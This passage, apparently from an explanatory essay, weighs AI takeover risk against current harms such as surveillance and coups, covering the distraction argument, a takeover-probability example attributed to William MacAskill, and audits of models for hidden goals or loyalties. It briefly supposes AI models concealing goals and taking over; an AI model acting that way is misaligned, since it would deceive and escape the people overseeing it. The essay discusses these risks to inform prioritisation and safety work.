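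*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions whether talk of existential risk caused the effects that critics blame on it. ChatGPT's success, for example, could explain the surges in both AI investment and concern about extinction. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible when people talk only about AI that doesn't exist yet and play down current harms, but speakers can avoid this by discussing both.

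### When does the ranking matter?

Ranking the two risks matters most when the same money or people could go to either. A foundation with $10 million might pay for tests of whether AI models hide their goals, or for lawsuits against illegal surveillance. A security researcher could spend five years protecting AI models from theft or protecting dissidents' phones from spyware. Political attention can be even scarcer, because a legislature may pass only one major AI law in several years.

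Even then, the larger risk shouldn't necessarily get all the effort. The philosopher William MacAskill gives an example in which there is a 90% chance of AI takeover, and other problems would halve the value of any future that avoided one. The future is then worth 10% × 50%, or 5%, of what it could be. Eliminating the takeover risk would raise that to 50%. Halving both the takeover risk and the loss from other problems would raise it to 55% × 75%, or about 41%, which is nearly as good and probably much easier. The other problems in his example include more than oppression, but the same reasoning applies. An early project on a neglected problem also often achieves more than an additional project on a popular one.

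Ranking the two risks matters much less when people can't easily switch between them, or when the same work reduces both. A constitutional lawyer may be excellent at challenging illegal surveillance but of little use in a machine-learning laboratory, so she doesn't need to settle which danger is greater before she takes a case. A company deciding whether to audit its models for hidden loyalties doesn't need to settle this either, because the audit helps against both coups and AI takeovers.

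Policymakers have to choose between the two risks when reducing one increases the other. A government that merges its country's AI companies into a single state project may gain time for safety tests, but it also makes a coup easier. Whether the merger is worthwhile depends on how likely each danger is, how bad it would be, and how much the merger would change the odds.
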